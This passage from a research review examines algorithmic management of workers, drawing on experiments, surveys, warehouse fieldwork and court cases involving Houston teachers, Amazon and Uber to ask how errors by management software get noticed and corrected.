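Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, looked more directly at complaints. In one experiment, 157 students met in groups on Zoom to think of themes for a theme park. A research assistant monitored some groups, while an "AI Technology Feed", a Zoom account the researchers had created, appeared to monitor the others. After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas, regardless of how many it had.

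When the researchers later asked for comments on the study, 31 percent of the students in the AI groups criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 percent of those the assistant had monitored. Students in the AI groups also produced fewer ideas when they next worked alone, averaging 6.1 instead of 8.4.

The assistant had entered the room and spoken, while the AI account sent text, which could have caused some of the difference. In a repeat with 117 people, both sent the same kind of written message. The gaps were smaller but remained: 12 percent criticised the AI and nobody criticised the assistant, and the average number of ideas was 6.2 under the AI and 7.7 under the assistant. (The 12 percent was only seven people.)

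Schlund and Zitek interpret both the criticism and the lower output as resistance to a loss of autonomy. People did feel less free under the AI, and this statistically accounted for the criticism but not for the lower output. The students may have come up with fewer ideas because the AI's message put them off, rather than because they were resisting. One wrote that the message made the situation "just more stressful and less creative".

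In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity. They told some that people would rate the messages and others that an AI would. Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those who expected an AI spent 12 to 14 percent less time writing. Among those who cared more, the type of evaluator made no detectable difference. Offering money for good messages made people write for longer but did not remove the gap.

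The volunteers thought the AI less fair and less transparent than human raters, but their doubt that it could recognise a good message mattered most. That doubt is a sensible reason to make less effort, because the theory of supervision implies that unreliable checks weaken the incentive to work. The effect on the messages was small, at most about two points on a 100-point scale.

Evaluation by software may also make workers less helpful to each other. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,153 participants in total. In one, people read about a manager who either worked alone or used an algorithm. According to the researchers' account, published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), people became less willing to help others only when the manager used the algorithm to evaluate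 performance, not when the manager used it for scheduling.

New couriers often learn from experienced ones that a deduction is a mistake and whom to write to about it. If experienced couriers stop helping, newcomers may never find out, which could weaken oversight in a way that no complaints log would record.

There is much less experimental evidence about gaming the system or quitting. Schlund and Zitek asked 107 people to recall being monitored by a person and by AI. Their average desire to resist, on a scale that included gaming the monitoring and finding another organisation, was only 3.5 out of 7 for AI and 2.9 for a person. In another of their experiments, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. When the calls were used to evaluate them, they were slightly more inclined to quit under an algorithm than under a person, though the difference could be due to chance. The difference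 disappeared when the purpose was to help them improve. Neither experiment involved a job that participants could actually quit.

### Why some workers accept a machine and others resist

Workers' reactions seem to depend partly on what the machine does. Alibaba's pickers received tasks from it, whereas Schlund and Zitek's students received criticism. Granulo and colleagues compared scheduling with evaluation directly, and their result is consistent with this explanation. But the employees in Tong's experiment did worse when they learned that their feedback came from AI, even though the feedback helped them do their jobs, so the machine's function can't be the whole explanation.

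The type of work probably matters too. Counting the items on a picking list takes little judgement, but deciding whether a fundraising message is moving does, and many people doubt that software has any. If that doubt is the main problem, resistance should fade as people come to think better of AI. In Abel's study, it had not faded much after a week. The volunteers still thought AI evaluations less fair and less effective, even if the AI had rated their own message highly.

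People also judge a machine against the boss they would otherwise have. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that workers value a machine's consistency most when they expect a human manager to be biased. A warehouse picker has good reason to prefer an algorithm if the supervisor gives the easy lists to his own cousin, but may not if the supervisor is fair and helpful.

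In two studies, explaining how an AI system worked did not make people trust or accept it more. Abel and colleagues truthfully told one group of volunteers that the AI would consider how sympathetic, emotionally powerful and relatable each message was. The volunteers believed this, but they did not trust the AI more or write for longer. Abel and colleagues also cite a study by Dargnies and colleagues, in which removing gender profiling from a hiring algorithm made people more willing to let it evaluate them, but explaining how it worked did not.

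In these experiments, people received general explanations of a system in advance. A courier whose account has been restricted needs to know which fact decided her case. If she were told "Your phone was 90 metres from the address", she might not like the software any better, but she could reply that the entrance is on another street. None of these experiments tested whether explaining a specific decision in this way helps people correct mistakes.

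Giving workers some choice looks more promising. Kyung's *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker* describes an experiment with members of a large delivery riders' union in Asia. Some riders had to take the orders an algorithm assigned, some chose from a list it recommended, and the rest worked without it. Riders who could choose took longer over deliveries than those who couldn't, but they made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also felt more capable and autonomous than either of the other groups. A rider may know which restaurant is always slow, and a list lets her avoid it without having to dispute an assigned order.

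The experiments can't show how much the stakes matter, because the stakes were low in nearly all of them and nobody lost a livelihood. A person who doesn't mind a poor rating for a theme park might fight hard against being fired, or might be too frightened to say anything.

### Lower pay without more protest

Dong and colleagues studied how people respond when an AI manager actually sets their pay. They built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 players each tried three times to craft an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

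Each player had one of four managers: a skilled human player, a skilled human player with advice from a program, that program acting alone, or a second program. The first program followed rules about how far a player had got towards the pickaxe, while the second had learned from people's ratings of recorded games.

| Manager | Ratings of "advanced" | Average pay per attempt | Fairness compared with a human manager |
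|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29¢ | – |
| Human with AI advice | 31% | 26¢ | No clear difference |
| Rule-based program | 1% | 18¢ | No clear difference |
| Learned program | 1% | 11¢ | Lower |

The rule-based program paid about 40 percent less than the human managers, yet players thought it just as fair and stayed about as motivated. Players felt badly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they rated their own skill. This reaction was much weaker under the rule-based program. The reaction returned when a human delivered ratings influenced by the program, which suggests that players took a low rating less personally when no human gave it.

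The learned program cut pay by about 60 percent, and players found it less fair and lost motivation. The two programs also judged players differently, so the experiment can't show whether players objected to the lower pay or to how they were judged.

The program underpaid by the standards of both the players and the human managers. The players' ratings of themselves imply average pay of about 28 cents, very close to what the human managers paid. It isn't certain that the program's low ratings were mistakes, since the human managers may have been too generous. Dong and colleagues warn that a machine's apparent impartiality could allow "silent exploitation".

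The setting probably exaggerated the silence. The players were mostly young men, the job lasted about 40 minutes, and they could not talk to each other or to their managers. Warehouse workers would compare their pay at lunch, and some would notice that almost nobody was getting the top rate.

Even so, the result gives firms reason not to judge an AI manager by the number of complaints, which depends on both how many errors it makes and what share of them workers object to. Suppose a firm's supervisors make 1,000 wrong evaluations a month and workers object to 30 percent of them, producing 300 justified complaints. The firm then installs software that makes 1,200 wrong evaluations a month, but workers think the software is impartial and object to only 15 percent. Justified complaints fall to 180, so the change looks like a success. But even if the firm corrects every error it hears about,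 the number left uncorrected rises from 700 to 1,020.

Complaints can also mislead in the other direction. Schlund and Zitek's students got the same unfounded message from both monitors, but they criticised the monitoring nearly five times as often when it seemed to come from AI. A manager who saw only the comments would have concluded that the AI was much worse at the job. Comparing random samples of each monitor's decisions would be fairer.

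This also adds to the theoretical prediction that workers will appeal only errors that they can see and that cause them large losses. The Minecraft players could see their ratings and knew exactly what they had lost, but some apparently minded less because the manager was a program.

### Giving workers a way to answer back

A worker who wants to object needs someone to object to. The staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said that people presumed the AI's output was correct, and that they had fewer reasons and chances to raise questions once it took over some of the coordination. Managers tended to see a refusal to comply as a disruption to everyone else's work, while the worker usually saw only her own task.

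None of the experiments above randomly assigned some workers a way to dispute decisions. The nearest evidence is a study of Wikipedia by the information systems researcher Jason Thatcher and four colleagues, published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes the study, which examined the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism such as spam and deliberate falsehoods. ClueBot caught about 70 percent of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it could also remove edits that volunteers had made in good faith.

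Thatcher and colleagues analysed several weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the bot awaited approval. The editors could not change the program themselves, so they took their objections to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, and the committee took them to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and set up formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time.

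This is the best example here of workers correcting the system that manages them. It also fits the argument that a single system is easier to repair, since each improved rule applied to every editor.

This is a case study with no comparison group in which editors had no say, so the developers might have reduced the error rate even without the editors' input. The editors also had advantages that few employees have. They argued in public, before the bot had full approval, and in front of a committee that could restrict it. As volunteers, they had no wages to lose by complaining, whereas a courier who criticises her app may worry that it will offer her fewer orders.

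Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes an OECD laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing companies. The researchers varied the design of a simulated algorithmic management system so that participants could see how different versions affected productivity and the quality of their jobs. Workers, managers and representatives of the works council, the elected body that speaks for staff in German firms, then discussed which design to adopt. They agreed on one that they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

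The words "they believed" matter because the agreement concerned a simulation. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, write that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality", which is more than the experiment established. The experiment also involved three firms from one industry, in a country where works councils are well established, so it can't show what would happen at a delivery platform whose couriers have never met. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* calls for studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

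Consultation could still reduce errors because workers and their managers know things that the designers don't, which is also why Peru's program failed. Pickers could point out before the launch that one aisle is always blocked in the morning, and the designers could allow for it. But Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence, and they want unions to bargain over its design.

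But nobody can foresee every mistake, however early the discussion starts. The apartment block that led to the courier's restriction was new, so she could not have mentioned its entrance when the company was designing the app. A permanent way to reach somebody who could change the program, like the one Wikipedia's editors obtained, would have helped her.

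## Surveys and studies inside workplaces

The experiments mostly left out the supervisors between the software and the staff. Theory predicts that these supervisors will keep responsibility for decisions but lose real authority over them. Researchers have tested this by surveying many managers and workers and interviewing a few at length.

### How many firms use the tools

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey asked about 15 kinds of software. Four instruct workers, for example by allocating shifts, and seven monitor them, recording things such as their speed or the tone of their phone calls. The other four evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping leaderboards, or rewarding and sanctioning performance. A firm counted as a user of algorithmic management if it had at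 least one of the 15.

| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The four European countries ranged from 76 percent in Italy to 81 percent in France. American firms also had more of the tools, and over three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more.

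These figures are high partly because the definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock could count. Across the six countries, 14 percent of firms had tools for sanctioning poor work, compared with 23 percent that had tools for rewarding good work. AI managers that can discipline people are therefore much rarer than the first column suggests.

A European Commission poll of small and medium-sized companies, published in October 2026, found that a lower share, 42 percent, used AI or algorithmic management, and that 49 percent did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. Aloisi and De Stefano introduce their commentary by saying that nearly half of employers distrust AI for staffing decisions, "yet 42 per cent already use it".

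That makes employers sound more inconsistent than the poll can show, because the 42 percent covers use for any purpose. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 47 percent of the firms that used the tools used them for customer service, the most common purpose, 36 percent for monitoring performance and 30 percent for logistics, planning and scheduling. *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (EUbusiness, 2026) gives the 36 percent as a share of all the firms interviewed. The percentages must be shares of the firms that used the tools, since 47 percent of all firms can't use a tool for customer service if only 42 percent use it for anything. So about 15 percent of all the firms monitored performance with these tools, and about 13 percent used them for logistics, planning and scheduling.

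The users and the distrustful firms also add up to only 91 percent, so in principle the two groups might not overlap. Some firms surely belong to both, but those positions can be consistent. An employer might reasonably let software draft next week's shifts but not let it choose whom to dismiss.

In the same poll, 90 percent of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2 percent of decisions were fully automated. This is reassuring about formal authority, but it is weak evidence that people have real control, because the 90 percent could include firms whose supervisors rubber-stamp what the software proposes.

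The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across all EU member states in 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Ninety percent used digital devices at work and 30 percent used AI, most commonly for writing and translation. The 30 percent figure is the share of workers who use AI, not the share whom software manages. The Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI* (2025) reports that workers' experiences were largely positive, but that technologies for monitoring and managing them can increase stress.

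### Managers who feel freer

The OECD survey contains the best evidence against the prediction. Sixty percent of managers who used the tools said their own decisions had improved, which they attributed to having more information, deciding faster and having more autonomy. If the software had taken away their real authority, many of them would probably have noticed and resented it. Sixty percent also said they now needed more analytical skill, and 32 percent said they needed more social skill, such as empathy or the ability to resolve conflicts. Managers who only approved a program's output would need less of both.

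However, managers may judge the quality of their own decisions poorly, as the participants in Green and Chen's experiments did. They know more about their own autonomy, but they may be judging it relative to their bosses rather than the software. A manager who can now look up the weekly figures instead of waiting for head office to send them has gained autonomy from her boss, and she may feel freer even if the software has started choosing the shifts.

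The survey also covered mid-level managers, while the prediction is mainly about the supervisors below them. The survey could only reach managers who still had jobs, so it could not record the loss of authority at a firm that had replaced all its dispatchers with an app.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers had at least one concern about the tools. The most common, at 28 percent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. This doesn't quite fit the prediction either, because accountability would be clear, though unfair, if supervisors kept the responsibility. It seems closer to the blurred accountability that Stark and Vanden Broeck describe. Another 27 percent said they could not follow the software's logic. This bears more directly on real authority, since a manager who doesn't know why the system marked someone down will struggle to tell when to overrule it.

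Nearly 90 percent of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD calls this encouraging but says researchers still need to measure whether the safeguards work. Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers. In response, TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these consultations were mainly with managers.

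Surveys of workers are more negative. A policy study from the think tank FEPS describes a Norwegian survey in which algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, heavier workloads, lower trust and more stress. In Finland, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about algorithms or felt able to influence their use. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a Eurofound study that links performance monitoring to exhaustion and to conflict between work and family. These are associations, and the cause could run the other way, because firms that already push their staff hard may be the most likely to monitor them.

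The managers and the workers could both be right. If discretion is moving up inside firms, as Bovens and Zouridis found in Dutch agencies, a mid-level manager with a dashboard would gain autonomy while a picker lost it, and a frontline supervisor might do either. No survey can settle this by asking people how they feel. Data on how often each supervisor disagreed with the software, and what happened next, would help, but none of these surveys collected it.

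### Supervisors who answer for the software

*Caught in the Loop*, a 2026 conference paper by Özdemir, Alizadeh and colleagues, supports the prediction most directly. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, frontline supervisors under algorithmic management are held accountable for outcomes that they can neither fully understand nor contest. Understanding the system could help a supervisor know what to object to, but the supervisor would also need somebody to take the objection to.

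The interviews by Lee and colleagues show how each obstacle can arise. Five of the 16 workers, all in the United States, used systems that directed their work or that they were expected to follow. One of the five, a recruiting director, said that once the AI's recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." He could overrule it, but he had to explain himself to his team. Even a small burden like this could matter a lot over hundreds of decisions. Suppose he has at least mild doubts about one candidate in five and strong doubts about one in fifty. If he speaks up only when his doubts are strong, he will stay silent about nine out of ten of his doubts.

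A crew member at a chain described a different change. She said the scheduling system was "like a new manager", and the human who remained was "someone that comes in once a week" to check that staff were following it. A supervisor who visits weekly is unlikely to be there when two people call in sick, so she can't easily learn that the schedule was wrong. Another crew member said that staff complied for a while after these visits, then went back to doing what they preferred. The software therefore controlled the work less than its designers intended, but the supervisor had not regained that control.

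The starkest accounts came from bank staff, whose software approves or refuses loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said of customers. A loan officer could only apologise when two friends in very similar circumstances got opposite answers. Two branch managers described refused applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. The managers thought the refusals failed to take these causes into account, but the system gave them few ways to add that information or change the result.

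These decisions were about customers, so they are only a parallel to the management of staff, though a close one. A branch manager who knows about the flood but has nowhere to enter it is in the same position as a dispatcher who knows about the courier's apartment block but can't get that information into the fraud model. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) discuss similar work in on-demand ride-pooling, where the people who carry out an algorithm's decisions also have to anticipate and smooth over friction with users. A driver might have to explain to a passenger why the van is turning away from her stop. The firm often doesn't see this work, so it may think the algorithm's decisions are better received than they are.

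Lee and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists and flyers, and they acknowledge that each type of system in their study came almost entirely from one industry. The bankers' helplessness might therefore come as much from banking as from the software. Interviews like these can show that a mechanism exists and how it feels to the people affected, but a sample of 16 is too small to show how common it is.

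### Managers who still ask why

The Amazon workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* describe supervisors with much more power. EunJeong Cheon spent two years following three online communities of warehouse workers, then interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. The workers scanned almost everything they touched, and software used the scans to calculate each person's rate, the number of items they handled per hour. Workers in the online communities said a new picker had to handle more than 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. The software also recorded gaps between scans as "time off task".

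Nearly all the interviewees said that the record was often wrong. Scanners logged people out without warning, and conveyor lines broke down. When a gap in the record exceeded a few minutes, a manager asked for an explanation and decided whether to clear it. "Sometimes they'll believe you and just leave it alone," one worker said, but other times the manager called it the worker's fault and gave a verbal warning. Another worker's record showed an hour-long break that the worker had never taken. The managers accepted this, which the worker put down to being on good terms with them.

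In these conversations, the managers looked for context, used their judgement and changed the record, so the conversations were more than a formality and the prediction is not entirely right. Managers could also edit the record for their own purposes. One interviewee said that managers recoded workers' hours to hide poor results in their own productivity figures, and another said that some used the tracking to harass people. This is much like the discretion Lipsky described, which also included favouritism.

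One possible reason the supervisors in *Caught in the Loop* seem so much weaker than those in the warehouse study is that the warehouse study included no interviews with managers. A picker sees a manager who can clear a warning as powerful, but that manager may feel powerless because he has to enforce a target he didn't choose and answer for his own figures at the end of the shift.

The decisions differ too. *Between control and participation*, a study of a logistics firm, divides algorithmic management into setting goals, producing data and analysing data. The Amazon managers had authority over parts of data production and analysis, since they could correct an entry and decide what it meant. Nothing in the interviews suggests that they could change the target rate. A supervisor can therefore excuse twelve idle minutes but have no say in whether 200 items an hour is a reasonable target.

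It also matters that a warehouse manager can check in person, by seeing that the belt has stopped or asking the person at the next station. The warehouse software flagged possible problems for a human to investigate, whereas the banks' software supplied conclusions. The sociologist Wood argued in 2021 that most algorithmic management depends on managers' input in this way, and that ride-hailing platforms are a rare exception. If he is still right, many supervisors may have kept the kind of authority that the Amazon workers describe. But most of Cheon's material dates from 2020 to 2022, and firms have had several years to automate these inquiries.

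The warehouse evidence also has limits. People who join an online forum about their job may have more grievances than their colleagues, or may be better informed. Many of those Cheon approached refused to talk, often because of their confidentiality agreements. The interviewees also had to infer how the tracking worked, and they sometimes guessed wrong. One assumed that a computer recorded everything she did, until a manager told her that he entered some of it by hand. Another worker said that more than two hours of idle time meant instant dismissal. That may be accurate, but Amazon's own letter about automatic terminations, which belongs with the court records, is a better source.

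Other fieldwork is on a similar scale. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 call centre workers in Britain and Greece. *Lost in Automation?* (2025) draws on 51 interviews at three Spanish "dark stores" (small warehouses that serve only delivery orders). The Spanish study usefully includes both middle managers and the staff under them. To resolve the disagreement about supervisors' authority, researchers would need to interview both groups and compare their accounts with a log of which flags the managers cleared.

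### Twelve minutes at a stopped belt

The warehouse interviews are detailed enough to trace an error through such a workplace. The picker and the times below are invented, but the steps come from workers' accounts.

A picker works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a target of 200 items an hour. At 10:14 a.m. the conveyor belt that carries away her full containers jams, and she has nowhere to put the next item. She waits until the belt restarts at 10:26, then starts scanning again.

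A worker's scanner has stored two items and the time she scanned each one, but not the jam that delayed her. A maintenance system elsewhere in the building may have recorded the jam to the second. The tracking software finds a twelve-minute gap between the scans. This exceeds the limit, which interviewees put at between two and five minutes, so the software labels the gap as time off task. Nobody has made a judgement about her yet. The entry records the gap accurately but wrongly implies that she was responsible for it.

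If a manager comes over at 10:40 and asks, the worker can point at the belt that jammed. If he remembers the jam, or her neighbour confirms it, he clears the entry, and oversight has corrected the software's error. Oversight would also have worked, with more effort, if he had doubted her and called maintenance. But he might not believe her. If she is new and he barely knows her, she has only her word, and the burden of proof is on her from the start because he is asking her to explain time that the software has already recorded as idle.

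A manager may never ask a picker why the system flagged her for time off task. Suppose a conveyor belt that serves sixty pickers jams, and the system flags all of them. Talking to each one for two minutes would take the manager two hours. If he realises after the third conversation that the flags all have the same cause, he can clear the rest together. If he is busy and gets to only twenty, the other forty entries stay as they are. A month later, someone reviewing a picker's record for a possible warning will see twelve minutes of time off task with no explanation, and won't be able to tell whether she had no excuse or nobody checked. By then she may not remember the morning, and the manager who could have vouched for her may have moved to another building.

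The jam also lowers her rate. If she picks 200 items an hour for the rest of the shift, she finishes with 1,960 instead of 2,000, ignoring breaks, or 98 percent of the target. One interviewee said that managers treated even 99.6 percent as underperformance if they didn't think the worker had an excuse. To catch up, she would have to pick about 205 an hour until six o'clock. A manager who clears the idle time but forgets the rate has corrected only half of the error, and she may not find out until someone warns her about her speed.

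The cheapest remedy is to connect the belt's log to the scanners' log, so that the software ignores gaps during a jam. This would remove all sixty flags without anyone having to take the pickers' word for what happened. The firm would still need a manager with time to ask about other gaps, such as that of a picker who stopped to help a colleague who felt faint. The firm could also mark each entry as checked or unchecked, which would at least keep a reviewer from treating a missing explanation as evidence of fault.

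Scheduling software can also fail to record the fact that decides a case. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the difficulty of aligning such software with labour law, drawing on the views of several stakeholder groups. Some American cities require employers to announce shifts about two weeks ahead and to pay extra if they change them later. If a shop manager asks a cashier in person to stay until nine, and she taps "accept" on her phone, the software might record a voluntary swap and pay her nothing extra. Whether the law entitles her to the money depends on who asked for the change, which the software did not record. The manager is responsible for the roster, but he may not know that the software logged his request as a voluntary swap.

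### What workers teach one another

Amazon did not always tell new staff how it tracked them, so they found out from colleagues, search engines and online communities. They also learned what they called tricks. A picker whose route was too spread out could log out for five minutes, wait for the software to give the route to someone else, and log back in to get a better one. Someone stowing ten copies of a book could scan the same copy ten times and then shelve the whole pile. One worker printed the barcodes for shelves and items so she could scan them without walking to each shelf.

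Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this behaviour, since the firm rewards scans and the workers supply them. It isn't always bad for the firm. The book trick saves time if the worker has counted correctly. But logging out to avoid a bad route passes it to someone else, whose rate then suffers for a reason the software doesn't record.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* compares the tricks to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers competed to beat their quotas. The games gave workers some satisfaction and a sense of control, and also led them to produce more for the company. Most of the warehouse tricks also help people meet the target without challenging it. A worker who prints her own barcodes has less need to complain that the rate is too high. Her manager and whoever sets next year's rate see that she is meeting it.

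Friends also covered for each other. A worker who needed the toilet could ask the person at the next station to stow an item after two or three minutes, so that no gap appeared. This qualifies Granulo and colleagues' finding that people became less willing to help others when an algorithm evaluated them. In the warehouse, evaluation by software gave people a new reason to help, at least when they were friends and the help took thirty seconds.

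The log shows a picker at a stopped belt as idle even though she is ready to work. Workers' tricks cause the opposite error. A worker helped by a friend at the next station appears to be working when he is in the toilet. An auditor who relied on the log alone would warn the wrong one. The workers know which entries are false, but telling the auditor would reveal the tricks that protect them. Cheon and her co-author Ingrid Erickson expected that their interviewees had not told them about every trick.

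## Court cases, audits and appeal records

Warehouse workers often know which entries in their records are false, but they have good reasons not to tell an auditor. Courts and regulators can make a company hand over documents and explain its decisions, and sometimes they can inspect its software, so they don't depend on workers volunteering information. Researchers can therefore use court and regulatory files to test two predictions from the theory: that appeals catch only errors that workers can see and that seriously harm them, and that one fault will often harm many workers at once.

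Court files can't show how common errors are, because a dispute reaches court only if someone notices a problem, cares enough to fight over it, and finds a lawyer or an ally. Lawsuits over lost jobs would outnumber lawsuits over four-dollar pay deductions even if errors in deductions were a hundred times as common.

### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a score bought from the software company SAS. This "value-added" score compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the Texas average for the same grade or course. The district divided the score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that a teacher at minus 2.01 fell into the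 lowest band and one at minus 1.99 did not, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals on whether the district met that goal. It fell well short, but removed between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers in each of three school years.

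A teacher who thought her score was wrong had strong formal rights at a hearing. She could bring a representative, see the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and present her own case. The district also gave her a list of her pupils, which she could check for children she had never taught. But she had no way to find a wrong test result elsewhere in the data or a bug in the program. SAS kept its code and equations secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

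Even if a teacher found an error, it would not have been fixed promptly. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". Correcting one teacher's data would probably change most other scores very little, but a hundredth of a point could move somebody into another band. This weakens the argument that a single system is easy to repair. When a score ranks workers against each other, correcting one result can change others, which gives the employer a reason to leave the error uncorrected.

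Judge Smith ruled in May 2017 that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that the secret scores denied them a fair procedure. He rejected their other claims, including that the score was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. The district settled in October. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

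The settlement came about five years after the district began using the scores to end contracts, and a year after it stopped buying them. The teachers had sued to end the practice, not for damages, and nobody established how many scores were wrong. According to the court record, the union identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to terminate because of low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or accepted another post without going through termination proceedings, so a count of appeals would have shown little of the scores' effect.

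The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors adjust their ratings of classroom teaching to match the scores. The district denied this, and the case settled without resolving the question. If the teachers were right, ratings that should have been an independent check on the software were partly based on its scores.

### Amazon's letter about Baltimore

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices, about a worker dismissed from a Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer said that Amazon's software tracked productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" for poor productivity or quality, without input from supervisors. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that about 300 full-time workers at the warehouse, roughly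 a tenth of the workforce, lost their jobs for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018.

When The Verge published the letter in April 2019, Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees, and said that supervisors could override the process. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that, according to the letter, a manager could stop a warning if the worker had a satisfactory answer, but the system automatically ended the worker's employment after several warnings.

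The letter and the reply can both be true if the software sends a warning unless a manager stops it, since the process is then automatic but a manager can override it. Each version suited its audience. An employer defending a dismissal benefits from showing that no supervisor singled the worker out, and one answering journalists benefits from showing that a person was in charge.

The number of warnings that managers cancelled would show how much control they had, but neither the letter as reported nor Amazon's reply includes it. Three hundred dismissals in 13 months is about 23 a month, few enough for someone to investigate each one. But the dismissals rested on earlier warnings, and a worker with a good excuse needed to give it at the time of each warning. A worker who let three minor warnings pass because none seemed worth an argument could be dismissed after the fourth, and by then she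 might be unable to prove that a jammed belt had caused the first. The prediction about appeals treats small errors and serious ones as separate, but here small errors that nobody contested could add up to a dismissal.

Amazon changed the system in June 2021. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that draws on The Verge's reporting, the company said it would average "time off task" over a longer period to get "more signal and less noise". Averaging helps a picker who loses twelve minutes to a jammed belt once in ten shifts, since that comes to just over a minute per shift, but it doesn't help a picker whose belt jams every day, although she is no more to blame. The change applied to everyone under the system, but it came nearly three years after the letter and too late for the people in Baltimore.

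### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Uber told four drivers in Britain and Portugal that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. It gave three of them no details of the alleged fraud. When the drivers sued, Uber said its software detected suspected fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the decision. The company's protocols required the staff to consider other facts as well as the software's output, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

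In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the decisions about those three drivers were nonetheless fully automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that they had contacted the drivers. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) adds that the staff worked in Krakow and that Uber never made their qualifications clear. The judges concluded that the staff's involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

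A conversation was the main difference between the decisions the court accepted as human and those it did not. This fits the experiments in which reviewers helped most when they had information the machine lacked. But the judges inferred the lack of real review from Uber's thin explanations, without watching its staff at work. They also ruled on how Uber made its decisions and what it disclosed, not on whether the drivers had cheated. Worker Info Exchange says the drivers are innocent, but it brought the case on their behalf.

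The drivers won their case but did not get an explanation quickly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the court found Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber had emailed one of the drivers about the alleged fraud more than three years earlier, in August 2020. In another case, in April 2021, an Amsterdam court gave Uber one week to restore the accounts of dismissed drivers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

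On the same day as the appeal ruling on the closed accounts, the court decided two cases about access to information, brought by six Uber drivers and three drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The Ola drivers wanted to see their "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles, and to learn how the company allocated trips. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that judgment, reports that Ola had wrongly refused to disclose this. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand a decision or challenge it. Both companies had argued that they needed to protect trade secrets, and Uber warned that disclosure could help people get around its fraud checks. The court considered a total refusal disproportionate.

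The rulings on information partly contradict the prediction that workers will challenge only large losses. A single fare matters little, but the judges noted that Uber's pricing system sets every passenger's fare and so determines a driver's income, and they ordered Uber to explain it. However, the drivers asked about the whole system rather than a particular fare, and they had the support of an organisation and a lawyer.

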